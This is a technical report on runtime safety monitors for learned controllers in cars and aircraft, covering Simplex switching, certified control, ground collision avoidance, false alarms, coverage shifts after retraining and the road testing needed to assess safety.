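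None of the steps depends on how the controller chooses its commands. In Popov and Strigini's terms, C(x) equals 1 for every demand, so the covariance is zero. A controller that gave random commands would be just as safe as a good one, although it would make no progress.

The argument holds only if the model of the vehicle and its surroundings is right, the sensors report the true state, the backup works as verified, and the switch acts on time. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing backup designs for ignoring the deadline by which the system must return to a safe course, or for limiting the region in which it can operate.

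Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection to using Simplex in cars. Simplex duplicates the controller but not the perception software that turns sensor data into a list of obstacles. If that software misses a lorry, the switch and the backup both treat the road as clear. The car can then hit the lorry even though the safety proof is valid, because the proof covers only the road as the software reports it.

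### How caution creates false alarms

With an exact model and the best possible backup, the switch would intervene only when an accident was about to become unavoidable, and there would be no false alarms. Designers don't have an exact model, so they assume the worst case. For an emergency brake, one such assumption is about how hard the car can brake. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). The table gives this distance at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), plus the distance the car travels in a tenth of a second, in case the monitor has to wait for its next check.

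| Assumed braking | Stopping distance | Gap at which the monitor brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s², a dry road | 13.8 m | 15.2 m |
| 4 m/s², a wet road | 24.1 m | 25.5 m |

Suppose the road is wet, so the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, and the controller fails to react to a stationary queue. The monitor that assumes a dry road brakes too late, and the car hits the queue at about 33 km/h. The monitor that assumes a wet road stops the car in time.

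Now suppose the road is dry and the controller works properly. It brakes at 5 metres per second squared to stop two metres behind the queue, so it starts to brake when the gap is 21.3 metres. The dry-road monitor does not intervene. The wet-road monitor overrides the controller at every queue when the gap is 25.5 metres, and each of these interventions is a false alarm because the controller would have braked in time.

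The controller could avoid them by braking earlier and more gently. If it braked at 3.5 metres per second squared, it would stay outside the wet-road monitor's limit throughout and lose only about 0.6 seconds per stop. Developers may therefore remove much of the drawback of a cautious monitor by training the controller with the monitor on, as in the previous section. The drawback is greater where the controller cannot simply leave more room. If the monitor also assumes that the car ahead could stop dead, the controller must stay 25.5 metres, or 1.8 seconds, behind it, and in city traffic another driver may pull into that gap.

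### Reachability on a one-tenth-scale car

Musau and colleagues built a Simplex system for F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racing car, and tested it mostly in simulation. Their switch relied on reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system could reach within a set time. Their analysis extends an algorithm from *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016).

Twenty times a second, the switch assumed that the car would keep following the controller's latest command for one second. It covered all the positions the car could reach in that second with a chain of rectangles. It did the same for other cars, assuming they would hold their speed and direction. If the car's rectangles overlapped an obstacle, a wall or another car's rectangles, the backup took over. The rectangles always cover somewhat more than the positions a car could reach, so the switch repeated the calculation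 with finer steps until its 25 milliseconds ran out.

The backup steered towards open space at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stopped if anything came within half a metre. The controller regained control only after 30 safe commands in a row (1.5 seconds). This delay prevents the rapid switching in the earlier lorry example.

Three controllers drove the car. One followed the centre line of the track, and another steered towards the widest gap. The third was a neural network that steered from camera images and had learned to imitate a path-following controller on an empty track. Each drove at three speeds, with two or three opposing cars, and with or without fixed obstacles. Each controller did five one-minute runs of each combination, for a total of 60. The table shows the total number of runs with a collision.

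| Controller | Without Simplex | With Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the centre line | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Neural network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The same switch and backup eliminated all collisions for one controller and about 70 percent for another, but increased them for the third. The benefit still depended on the controller, a dependence the Simplex argument is meant to rule out. But that argument assumes a verified backup, and Musau and colleagues did not verify theirs because they wanted to test the switch. They also point out that another car can swerve so suddenly that no response prevents a collision.

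The gap-seeking controller had ten collisions when it ran with Simplex, all at the lowest speed setting with two opponents. It had none under the same conditions without Simplex. Musau and colleagues don't explain this. The backup may have been too slow, since opponents driving at 0.5 metres per second could have hit a car moving at 0.3. But the backup also did most of the driving at the higher speed settings, where there were no collisions, so its slowness can't be the whole explanation.

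The runs without Simplex also indicate how common false alarms were, because the switch still classified each command but could not intervene. At 1 metre per second with three opponents, it classified more than a third of the gap-seeking controller's commands as unsafe, yet the car hit nothing in ten runs. The main reason is probably that the switch's prediction holds each command fixed for a second, which leaves out the corrections this controller makes after steering close to a wall.

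These alarms slowed the car considerably. With Simplex on and the speed set to 1.5 metres per second, the switch accepted only 13 to 17 percent of the gap-seeking controller's commands, so the car spent most of its time at a fifth of the intended speed or less. Musau and colleagues eliminated the remaining collisions by making the switch check further ahead, but the backup controller then drove even more of the time.

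In more than 6,000 further runs, they varied the uncertainty in the switch's model of the car's own physics, such as its response to the throttle. The table shows the share of time the neural network was allowed to drive.

| Uncertainty in the car's parameters | Exact position known | Position estimated from sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 77% |
| 15% | 76% | 65% |
| 25% | 56% | 52% |
| 35% | 39% | 33% |
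| 45% | 38% | 2% |

Moderate uncertainty did little harm, but the two kinds compounded each other. At 45 percent uncertainty with an estimated position, the rectangles covered about 240 times the area they covered at zero, and almost any command seemed to risk a collision.

### Controllers that must show their evidence

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to have three properties:

- Verifiable: it is small and simple enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing.
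- Tolerant: it intervenes only when the controller's action would be a safety risk.
- Sensitive: it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions.

A monitor must be tolerant to avoid false alarms and sensitive to avoid missing failures. Jackson and colleagues argue that an ordinary monitor for a car cannot be tolerant, sensitive and verifiable at once, because being both tolerant and sensitive takes sophisticated perception, which is too complex to verify.

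One example is a lidar monitor in snow. A simple monitor could ignore a few nearby reflections as probable snowflakes. If it ignores up to 10 percent of the points, it can miss a motorcycle that covers less than that. If it ignores fewer, it may brake for snow on an empty road. Software that recognises snowflakes would solve the problem, but engineers would then have to verify that software too. The argument is plausible but isn't a proof, and a sensor unaffected by snow would remove this particular conflict.

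Jackson and colleagues' solution, certified control, leaves the difficult perception to the controller. With each proposed action, the controller sends a certificate containing sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which ones to send but can't fabricate them. The monitor only checks the certificate, and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, which also made the simple checkers described at the start appealing.

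To drive straight on, for example, the controller selects lidar points in the lane ahead. Each point shows that the laser travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that every point is beyond the stopping distance, that the points reach all edges of the lane, and that the spaces between them are small enough. Any closer obstacle taller and wider than those spaces would have blocked some of the points and left a hole. The controller can leave out points that hit snowflakes, because the points around them still fill the lane. If it leaves out points that hit a real obstacle, the hole remains and the monitor rejects the certificate.

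The permitted spacing between points determines what the monitor can miss. *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the paper by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives a setting that rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 cm wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph (113 km/h). At 96 metres, the monitor could miss a motorcycle but not a car. Smaller spacing would catch the motorcycle but require more points. The monitor can also miss a tall, very thin object, and it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size.

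The researchers tested the design on another one-tenth-scale car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the road was otherwise clear. They then used plastic cables to simulate fallen branches and altered the controller so that it mistook them for snow and removed them. The monitor detected the gap and stopped the car. Under the researchers' definitions, the confetti test measures tolerance and the cable test measures sensitivity, although the 2021 paper swaps the labels. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller's side including libraries, and was short enough for them to prove correct by hand.

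Chow and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane markings. The controller submits a camera image and the lines it has found, and the monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines, which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. The monitor also rejected correct lines that were faded or hidden behind other cars.

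In a camera image, a strip of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, so Chow and colleagues added lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground. The monitor then rejected a false line they had taped to a raised platform. However, it had to rely on the controller's estimate of where the ground was.

All these tests are demonstrations, and neither version of the paper measures how often the monitor would stop a car needlessly in traffic. The monitor blocks a safe action if the controller fails to put together a good certificate for it. A controller that gets better at collecting evidence should cause fewer of these false alarms, whereas improving the controller does not much change how often the ordinary lidar brake raises them. Jackson and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed to produce a good certificate, but they admit that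 this is more problematic when stopping is itself risky.

The most serious limit of certified control is its assumption that designers can justify the controller's decisions with a logical argument. A single driving network, like the one in Terrosi and colleagues' simulation, has no separate step that identifies a clear lane, so it produces nothing to put in a certificate. Jackson and colleagues see this as a danger of such networks as much as a limit of their method.

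Developers could perhaps add a separate program to select the lidar points, since the monitor doesn't rely on the selection being correct. Jackson and colleagues do not test this, and the program would have no information about why the network chose a manoeuvre. Whenever the program failed to find evidence for a safe manoeuvre, the car would stop needlessly.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

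The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. Here the controller is a human pilot. The monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide from a project that develops open-source versions for other aircraft, lists three requirements in order of priority:

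1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks recovering the aircraft last, below preventing needless warnings, even though recovery is the purpose of Auto GCAS. When Auto GCAS is unsure of the aircraft's state, it does nothing, whereas a Simplex switch has to intervene early. For instance, if Auto GCAS can't confirm the data on the aircraft's orientation, it turns itself off, because a pull-up based on wrong data could fly the aircraft into the ground. The computers on Qantas Flight 72 acted on wrong data in this way.

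The second requirement matters because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. Suppose one version would prevent 95 percent of crashes if left on, but 40 percent of pilots turn it off because it annoys them. Another version prevents 90 percent, and every pilot leaves it on. If the pilots who turn the first version off are as likely to crash as the others, it prevents only 57 percent of crashes. With a learned controller, the developer can turn off the monitor, as Uber did with Volvo's emergency brake.

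An automatic ground collision avoidance system keeps needless interventions rare by waiting as long as possible and then pulling up hard. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) expresses this as two conditions. The aircraft must just touch a safety margin above the terrain at the lowest point of its path, and at least one control must be at its maximum until then.

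A simplified example shows why a harder pull-up can start later. An aircraft dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. If the pull-up bends its path with an acceleration of 50 metres per second squared, it follows an arc with a radius of 200² / 50 = 800 metres and loses another 107 metres before it levels out. At half that acceleration it loses 214 metres, so the system has to act about a second earlier. A pilot who was in control might have pulled up during that second anyway.

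A strong backup reduces false alarms because the monitor can wait longer before it intervenes. Slower aircraft that climb poorly can get a similar benefit from having several escape maneuvers. The FAA VAIL project's design for these aircraft can use a straight climb or a climbing turn to either side, so the monitor can wait until only one of the three is still possible. A car's automatic emergency braking system could also wait until the last moment and brake as hard as possible, but the traffic behind would have to stop just as suddenly.

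Before the system entered service, the test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014 on its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. A Lockheed Martin executive counted at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also lists three F-22s among the aircraft saved. The US Navy is about to install the system on two more aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

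The earlier accident record supports these claims. According to Fabara (2012), US Air Force F-16s had 34 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, or about 2.6 a year, with 24 deaths. The FAA VAIL project reports none in the first eight years or so after the Air Force fitted Auto GCAS. The system probably caused only part of the drop. Altunkaya and Ozkol cite seven aircraft saved up to 2019, or about 1.4 a year, which suggests that such crashes would have become rarer even without it. The comparison is rough because it does not account for how much the aircraft flew in each period.

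None of these sources gives the number of needless pull-ups in service, so they are not enough to apply the earlier break-even formula to the system. But a needless pull-up probably does little harm, since there is usually no traffic close behind, and a justified one saves a life and an aircraft.

### Interventions that vary in strength or timing

The designs so far either do not intervene or intervene fully. A monitor can also correct the controller gradually, as the drone's safety filter did in the previous section. Many such filters use a control barrier function, a number b that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the limit. The closer b is to zero, the more slowly the filter allows it to shrink.

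For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, b can be the remaining gap. A simple version of the rule is:

closing speed ≤ α × gap

The constant α sets the monitor's caution. The table compares two settings with a full emergency stop at 50 km/h, ignoring delays.

| Monitor | Gap at which it starts to act | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 13.8 m | 7 m/s² |
| Gradual, α = 0.5 per second | 27.8 m | 6.9 m/s² |
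| Gradual, α = 0.25 per second | 55.6 m | 3.5 m/s² |

If the lidar registers exhaust fumes as an obstacle for 0.3 seconds, just as the gap reaches the monitor's limit, the full stop takes nearly 8 km/h off the car's speed in that time. The gentlest setting takes off less than 4 km/h and is much less likely to surprise the driver behind, but it reacts to false readings up to 56 metres away, four times as far as the full-stop setting. In the break-even formula, gradual intervention lowers K, the harm from each false intervention, but raises f, the number of false interventions. Whether their product falls depends on how many more false readings there are at long range and how much more dangerous hard braking is than gentle braking.

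Altunkaya and Ozkol use a barrier function for ground collision avoidance, where b is the aircraft's height above the safety margin. Pilots regard a gentle, early correction as a nuisance, so they designed the barrier to act late and firmly. A fixed barrier that suited a shallow dive could act at the wrong moment in a steep one, so theirs adapts to the aircraft's pitch, bank and airspeed. They calculate the adjustments in advance so that the aircraft does not have to keep predicting its recovery path in flight. A second filter checks the system's own commands so that a pull-up cannot stall or overload the aircraft.

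In simulation, the design recovered an F-16 from 499 of 500 random dives. The true failure rate could be as high as about 1.1 percent, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. The test covered only one simulated aircraft and did not measure how often the design intervenes needlessly in ordinary flying.

Among the monitors from 2026 described earlier, the one in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* adapts its threshold, and the one in *Automata from Agent Traces* could use graded responses.

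An adaptive emergency brake could use both braking assumptions from the earlier example, 4 metres per second squared when a sensor detects a wet road and 7 otherwise. This would remove the false alarms at queues on dry roads, but coverage would then depend on the sensor. Suppose the sensor misses 5 percent of wet roads, and the monitor prevents every accident except on the wet roads the sensor misses. If a tenth of the controller's hazards occur on wet roads, coverage is 99.5 percent. If retraining removes mostly dry-road hazards, so that half of the remaining ones occur on wet roads, coverage falls to 97.5 percent and the missed share becomes five times as large, even though the monitor is unchanged.

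## What must be tested again when the controller changes

In the wet-road example, the monitor did not change, so a manufacturer would see no reason to measure its coverage again. It would be tempted to take the shortcut described at the start by keeping the old coverage C, measuring only the new controller's hazard rate h, and multiplying h by 1 − C to get the accident rate. With a target of one accident per 100 million km and 99 percent coverage, any new controller with at most one hazard per million km would pass.

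The shortcut fails because retraining can change C. In the driving simulation, the shortcut would have made the accident rate look 39 percent lower than it was. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the controller and monitor together every time the learned part changes, which they describe as much more onerous than assessing each separately.

### How far the pair has to drive

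The most direct test is to drive the new pair and count accidents. As calculated at the start, a manufacturer must drive about 300 million km without an accident to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one per 100 million km. For any other rate r, the distance is about 3/r, because the chance of driving n kilometres without an accident is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. One accident during the test raises the required distance from 300 million km to about 474 million, and two raise it to about 630 million.

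US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph (40 km/h) would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries are easier to test because they are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

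These distances apply to one version of the controller. If the manufacturer updates it every month, the fleet of 100 cars drives about 2.9 million km with each version. A month without accidents shows only that the accident rate is below about one per million km, which is 100 times the target in the example.

The requirements for aircraft are stricter still, with a usual limit of one per billion flight hours for each type of failure that could cause a catastrophe. Littlewood and Rushby show where this figure could come from. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible types of failure. To expect none of them in the life of the fleet, each type must occur less than about once per billion hours.

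Testing cannot confirm a very low failure rate by waiting for failures, because they take too long to occur. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Ten copies running continuously would take more than 100,000 years on average to produce the first failure, and even 10,000 copies would take 114 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) similarly describes the dependability required of critical software as often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art.

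### Why separate measurements do not shorten the road test

Measuring h and C separately for the new pair does not reduce the distance needed for road testing. To show that the monitor misses less than 1 percent of hazards, the manufacturer needs to see it handle about 300 hazards in a row. At one hazard per million km, that takes 300 million km, the same distance as the direct test.

The two distances are always the same. If m is the largest acceptable share of missed hazards, the test needs 3/m hazards, which takes 3/(m × h) kilometres. Since m × h is the target accident rate r, this distance is also 3/r. The shortcut therefore saves road testing only if the coverage figure comes from another source, such as an older controller or a simulator.

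A simulator is the better choice because it can run the new controller. Driving 300 million km at 50 km/h takes 6 million hours, so 10,000 simulations running in parallel in real time would finish in 25 days. A large company could afford this for some updates. But the result applies to real roads only if the simulated traffic contains the same hazards in the same proportions as real traffic, and if the simulated lidar fails in the same situations as the real one.

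Testers could reduce the work by sorting hazards into kinds, as in the earlier example with parked vehicles and hidden pedestrians. If the monitor's performance on each kind stays the same, they only need to measure how often the new controller produces each kind. This works well for common hazards. But if the monitor never catches one kind, every hazard of that kind ends in an accident, so the testers have to show that this kind alone occurs less than once per 100 million km. That again takes 300 million km.

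### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's bound, introduced at the start, offers a way around this problem when the monitor is so simple that it may contain no faults. For a nuclear reactor with a complex and a simple shutdown channel, the bound was pA × pB, where pA is the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand and pB is the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

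Littlewood and Rushby extend the argument to a controller that runs continuously with a monitor. If the controller violates a safety requirement at rate fA, and pB is the probability that the monitor could ever miss such a violation, the rate of missed violations is at most fA × pB.

The bound avoids the coverage problem by assuming that an imperfect monitor misses every hazard. A perfect monitor catches every hazard, so the kinds of hazard the controller produces don't matter in either case. Retraining can change fA, but pB depends only on how engineers built and checked the monitor.

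This greatly reduces the road testing needed. Suppose pB is one in a thousand and the target is again one accident per 100 million km. The manufacturer then only has to show that the new controller produces less than one hazard per 100,000 km. This takes 300,000 km without a hazard, which a fleet of 100 cars could drive in a little over three days.

However, pB is a degree of belief, and the resulting accident rate is an average over that belief. Every car in the fleet has the same monitor. There is a 99.9 percent chance that the monitor is perfect, in which case the fleet has no accidents of this kind. If it is imperfect, the fleet may have one per 100,000 km. Over 100 million km, the average is one accident, but an imperfect monitor could lead to 1,000. The manufacturer would probably discover the fault long before that many occurred.

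Assessors also have to justify a figure as low as one in a thousand. Littlewood and Rushby expect most of the remaining doubt to be about whether engineers wrote the requirement wrongly in formal language, or whether the running program differs from the verified model. They allow a further one in 10,000 for the chance that the proof software accepted a false proof. If final testing reveals a single failure, the claim of perfection no longer holds and engineers have to replace the whole channel.

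They add a term C* for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a danger that the shared requirements omit:

P(system fails) ≤ C* + (1 − C*) × pA × pB

(This report writes C* for the term they call C, because C already stands for coverage here.) With C* at one in 100,000 and both other probabilities at one in 1,000, the system fails on at most about 1.1 demands in 100,000, and nearly all of this comes from C*. If engineers cut both of the other probabilities tenfold, their product would fall from one in a million to one in 100 million, but the total would only fall to about one in 100,000. Assessors in Britain commonly refuse to accept claims of a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, because some doubt about the requirements always remains.

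Such caution is reasonable. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that intensive and expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents "are so often wrong". A manufacturer that relied on a possibly perfect monitor would depend heavily on one such analysis, since every later update would reuse the same pB.

### Unwanted activations

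A monitor that never misses a hazard may still intervene when it should not. Littlewood and Rushby therefore estimate a separate probability of imperfection for unwanted activations. With L again as the loss from an accident and K as the cost of a false intervention, their formula is:

loss per hour ≤ L × (M1 + fA × p1) + K × (M2 + g × p2)

Here p1 is the probability that the monitor could ever miss a violation, and p2 is the probability that it could ever intervene without one. If it can intervene without a violation, g is how often it does. M1 and M2 are the rates of missed failures and false interventions caused by parts that the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor.

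The monitor can miss a failure only when the controller fails, which is rare, but an unwanted activation can happen at any time. Suppose the controller violates a safety requirement once per 1,000 hours, and p1 and p2 are both one in 1,000. Ignoring shared parts, missed failures occur at most once per million hours. But if an imperfect monitor would activate needlessly once an hour, the formula allows one unwanted activation per 1,000 hours, a thousand times the rate of missed failures.

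For this reason, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that p1 could be one in 1,000, while p2 may have to be as low as one in a million. A higher p2 is acceptable if a false intervention does little harm, or if long tests have shown that g is small. Engineers may therefore need stronger evidence about needless interventions than about missed ones.

A monitor that was perfect in both senses and shared no unreliable parts with the controller would never do net harm in the way described earlier. It would raise no false alarms, however rare hazards became. But an alarm is false only if it violates the monitor's specification. If the specification requires braking whenever a car is inside the stopping distance, braking in the middle of a safe merge is correct behaviour, and the formula does not count it as a false alarm.

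### Whether a monitor that relies on sensors can be perfect

This gap between the specification and the real world caused a problem on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. The pilots of the Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor checked whether data from the aircraft's electronics were physically plausible, and its limit for the roll rate was 40 degrees per second. The stalled aircraft was actually rolling faster than that, but the monitor treated the readings as an electronic fault and triggered a reset, which temporarily blanked the pilots' main instrument displays.

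The monitor worked as specified, but the assumption that such a roll rate must be an error was wrong. Littlewood and Rushby argue that because assumptions of this kind are models of the outside world, they should be judged by fidelity rather than "perfection". Fidelity means how reliably the monitored condition matches the real event. The monitor's overall failure rate is then roughly the failure rate of its code plus that of the condition it checks.

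For the lidar brake, the second part would be much the larger. Suppose the controller produces one hazard per 100,000 km and the brake's code has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect. If the lidar never missed an obstacle, the bound on the accident rate would be one per 100 million km. If the lidar misses the obstacle in 2 percent of hazards, the bound rises to about one per 4.8 million km.

The 2 percent is also a share of this controller's hazards, so retraining can change it. If a new version produces just as many hazards, but in 10 percent of them the lidar cannot detect the obstacle in time, the bound rises to about one accident per million km. The sensor can therefore cause the same coverage problem even if the code is still perfect.

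Better sensors and software can reduce the 2 percent but not eliminate it, because neither cameras nor lidar can detect what is behind another vehicle. The National Academies committee expects that learned perception will never be perfect, so a monitor that depends on it cannot be called perfect either.

Some monitors have error rates that depend much less on the controller. Goodloe's example of a monitor that keeps an aircraft inside a fixed boundary needs only the aircraft's position, and engineers can state the condition exactly. The position may still be wrong, but if the errors come from, say, random receiver faults, they should be no more common with one controller than with another. An engineer could then reuse the monitor's error rate after a controller update with much more confidence. But if the controller navigates by the same receiver, a single fault can make the aircraft leave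 the boundary and prevent the monitor from detecting it, so the monitor needs its own receiver.

The choice of condition also matters. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps between the tanks, and the one in charge was giving correct commands that never reached the pumps. A backup system should have warned the crew, but the display showed its warning only if both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms.

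A monitor that checked whether each computer met its requirements would have missed this problem because the requirements were faulty, but one that checked the fuel level in the tanks feeding the engines would have detected it. For a learned controller, this is a reason to prefer monitors that check physical outcomes, such as distance or speed, over those that check whether the network is working normally. However, sensors have to measure those outcomes, and the more useful conditions may be harder to measure reliably.

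### Evidence from earlier versions

Engineers who cannot claim a perfect monitor may want to count the kilometres that earlier versions of the controller drove as evidence for the new one. One method, reliability growth modelling, fits a trend to the failure rates of successive versions and extends it to the newest. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed six bugs.

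They then calculated from this trend that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and that finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the data set, the results were between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These calculations assume that every correction continues the trend. Retraining is less predictable. For example, C3 crashed more often than C2 in the driving simulation.

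A more careful method is conservative Bayesian inference. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. The result can depend heavily on details of the initial belief that nobody can justify. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only one or two judgments and assumes the least favourable initial belief consistent with them. Zhao and colleagues applied this method to autonomous vehicles in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020).

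A simple case shows how it works. Let r be the highest acceptable accident rate and s a lower rate. Before testing, the assessor is confident to degree q that the new pair's rate is no higher than s. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly s if the assessor is right, and only just above r if not, which makes the two hardest to tell apart. After n kilometres without an accident, the confidence that the rate is acceptable is at least:

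q × e^(−sn) / (q × e^(−sn) + (1 − q) × e^(−rn))

The table gives the distance needed to reach 95 percent confidence, with r at one accident per 100 million km and s at one per billion km.

| Confidence before testing | Accident-free distance needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327 million km |
| 80% | 173 million km |
| 90% | 83 million km |
| 95% | None |

The amount of testing saved depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence. Starting at 50 percent saves nothing compared with the 300 million km of the ordinary test, while starting at 90 percent saves almost three quarters of that distance.

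Suppose the assessor is 95 percent confident that the old pair's accident rate was below s, and 90 percent confident that the update did not make the pair worse. The two doubts add up to at most 15 percent, so the assessor starts out at least 85 percent confident that the new pair's rate is below s, and the new pair needs about 134 million km of driving. But reaching 95 percent confidence in the old pair by driving alone would have taken 3 billion km without an accident, which only a very large fleet could manage.

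Tests of the controller alone cannot support the 90 percent, because it has to apply to the controller and monitor together. In the simulation, C5 was clearly better than C2 without the monitor, but it appeared to crash more often than C2 with the monitor on. Terrosi and colleagues, citing Zhao and colleagues, say a strong argument that updates never have this effect would be very desirable because it would allow a simple and sound safety argument. Their own results give reason to doubt that such an argument is available in general.

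### Replaying recorded hazards

Developers can also keep a library of hazards from earlier versions and test each new version on it. They can start a simulation a few seconds before each recorded hazard and let the new controller drive, once with the monitor and once without. The new controller may avoid the hazard, repeat it and be rescued by the monitor, or repeat it and crash. Replaying the old commands, as Terrosi and colleagues did to measure coverage, would not test the new controller, because it would have given different ones.

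This test is quick because it skips the millions of uneventful kilometres between hazards. It can show that an update has brought back an old failure or made one harder for the monitor to catch. But the library contains only situations in which older controllers failed, so the test can miss new failures.

In the earlier example with three versions, version 1 produced 80 hazards that were easy for the monitor and 20 that were hard, and had 20 accidents. Version 3 produced 10 easy hazards and 25 hard ones. Suppose five of the hard hazards occurred in places where version 1 had driven safely. A replay of version 1's hazards would then include at most 10 easy and 20 hard ones, and so at most 16.5 accidents. The developers would conclude that version 3 was safer than version 1, although version 3 had 20.5 accidents in total.

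Developers can therefore use a replay to reject an update, but they need more evidence to approve one. A replay is also less useful if they train the controller on the library, because the controller may learn those scenes without becoming safer elsewhere. The National Academies committee recommends that a separate team collect its own data for verification. It also proposes a catalogue of driving scenarios, with required performance in each, so that good results in common situations cannot hide poor results in rare ones.

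A catalogue of scenarios could help reveal shifts in coverage if testers recorded the failures the monitor missed in each scenario as well as the controller's errors. But the catalogue can only include scenarios that somebody has thought of. The committee acknowledges a related limit for detectors of unfamiliar inputs. A detector's accuracy in tests is a reliable guide only if the unfamiliar cases in the test resemble those the system will meet later, and nobody can check this before the system is in use.

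### What standards and rules require after an update

Civil aviation engineers repeat their safety analyses whenever they change a system, according to Goodloe. Littlewood and Rushby report that aircraft guidelines allow a system that needs the highest level of assurance, level A, to combine a main channel developed to the less strict level C with a monitor developed to level A. This fits their bound, which puts the greatest demands on the monitor. A learned controller would still need its own credible failure rate.

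IEC 61508, a general standard for programmable safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level. It also recognises that these tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

Road vehicles have their own standards. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a vehicle braking for a harmless reflection. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives guidance on artificial intelligence. A fall in coverage fits best under ISO 21448, because it can happen while the controller and the monitor both work as designed.

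UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, relies on a safety case, which the National Academies committee describes as a structured argument where evidence and logical reasoning must support every claim. A claim such as "the monitor prevents 99 percent of accidents" would need evidence from a particular version of the controller. After the controller is retrained, that evidence no longer supports the claim. A careful safety case would make this clear, but readers could miss it if the case listed coverage as a property of the monitor alone.

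UN Regulation 156, on software updates, has a similar weakness. It requires manufacturers to assess whether an update affects systems that authorities have already approved. A manufacturer could reasonably think retraining the controller does not affect an emergency brake with its own sensor and unchanged code. The manufacturer would then miss the change in coverage.

Rules on false activation are less exact than those on braking performance. UN Regulation 152, on emergency braking in cars, requires systems to be designed to avoid braking when no collision is imminent, but it sets no maximum rate of false activation. The US emergency-braking rule, as NHTSA adopted it in 2024, includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system must not brake substantially in either test.

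A monitor with one false intervention per 10,000 km, as in the break-even example, would almost certainly pass both tests. Yet regulators could limit the rate of false interventions much more easily than the rate of accidents. By the same 3/r rule, 30,000 km without a false intervention would show that the rate is below one per 10,000 km. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that distance in less than eight hours, so a manufacturer could repeat the test after every update.
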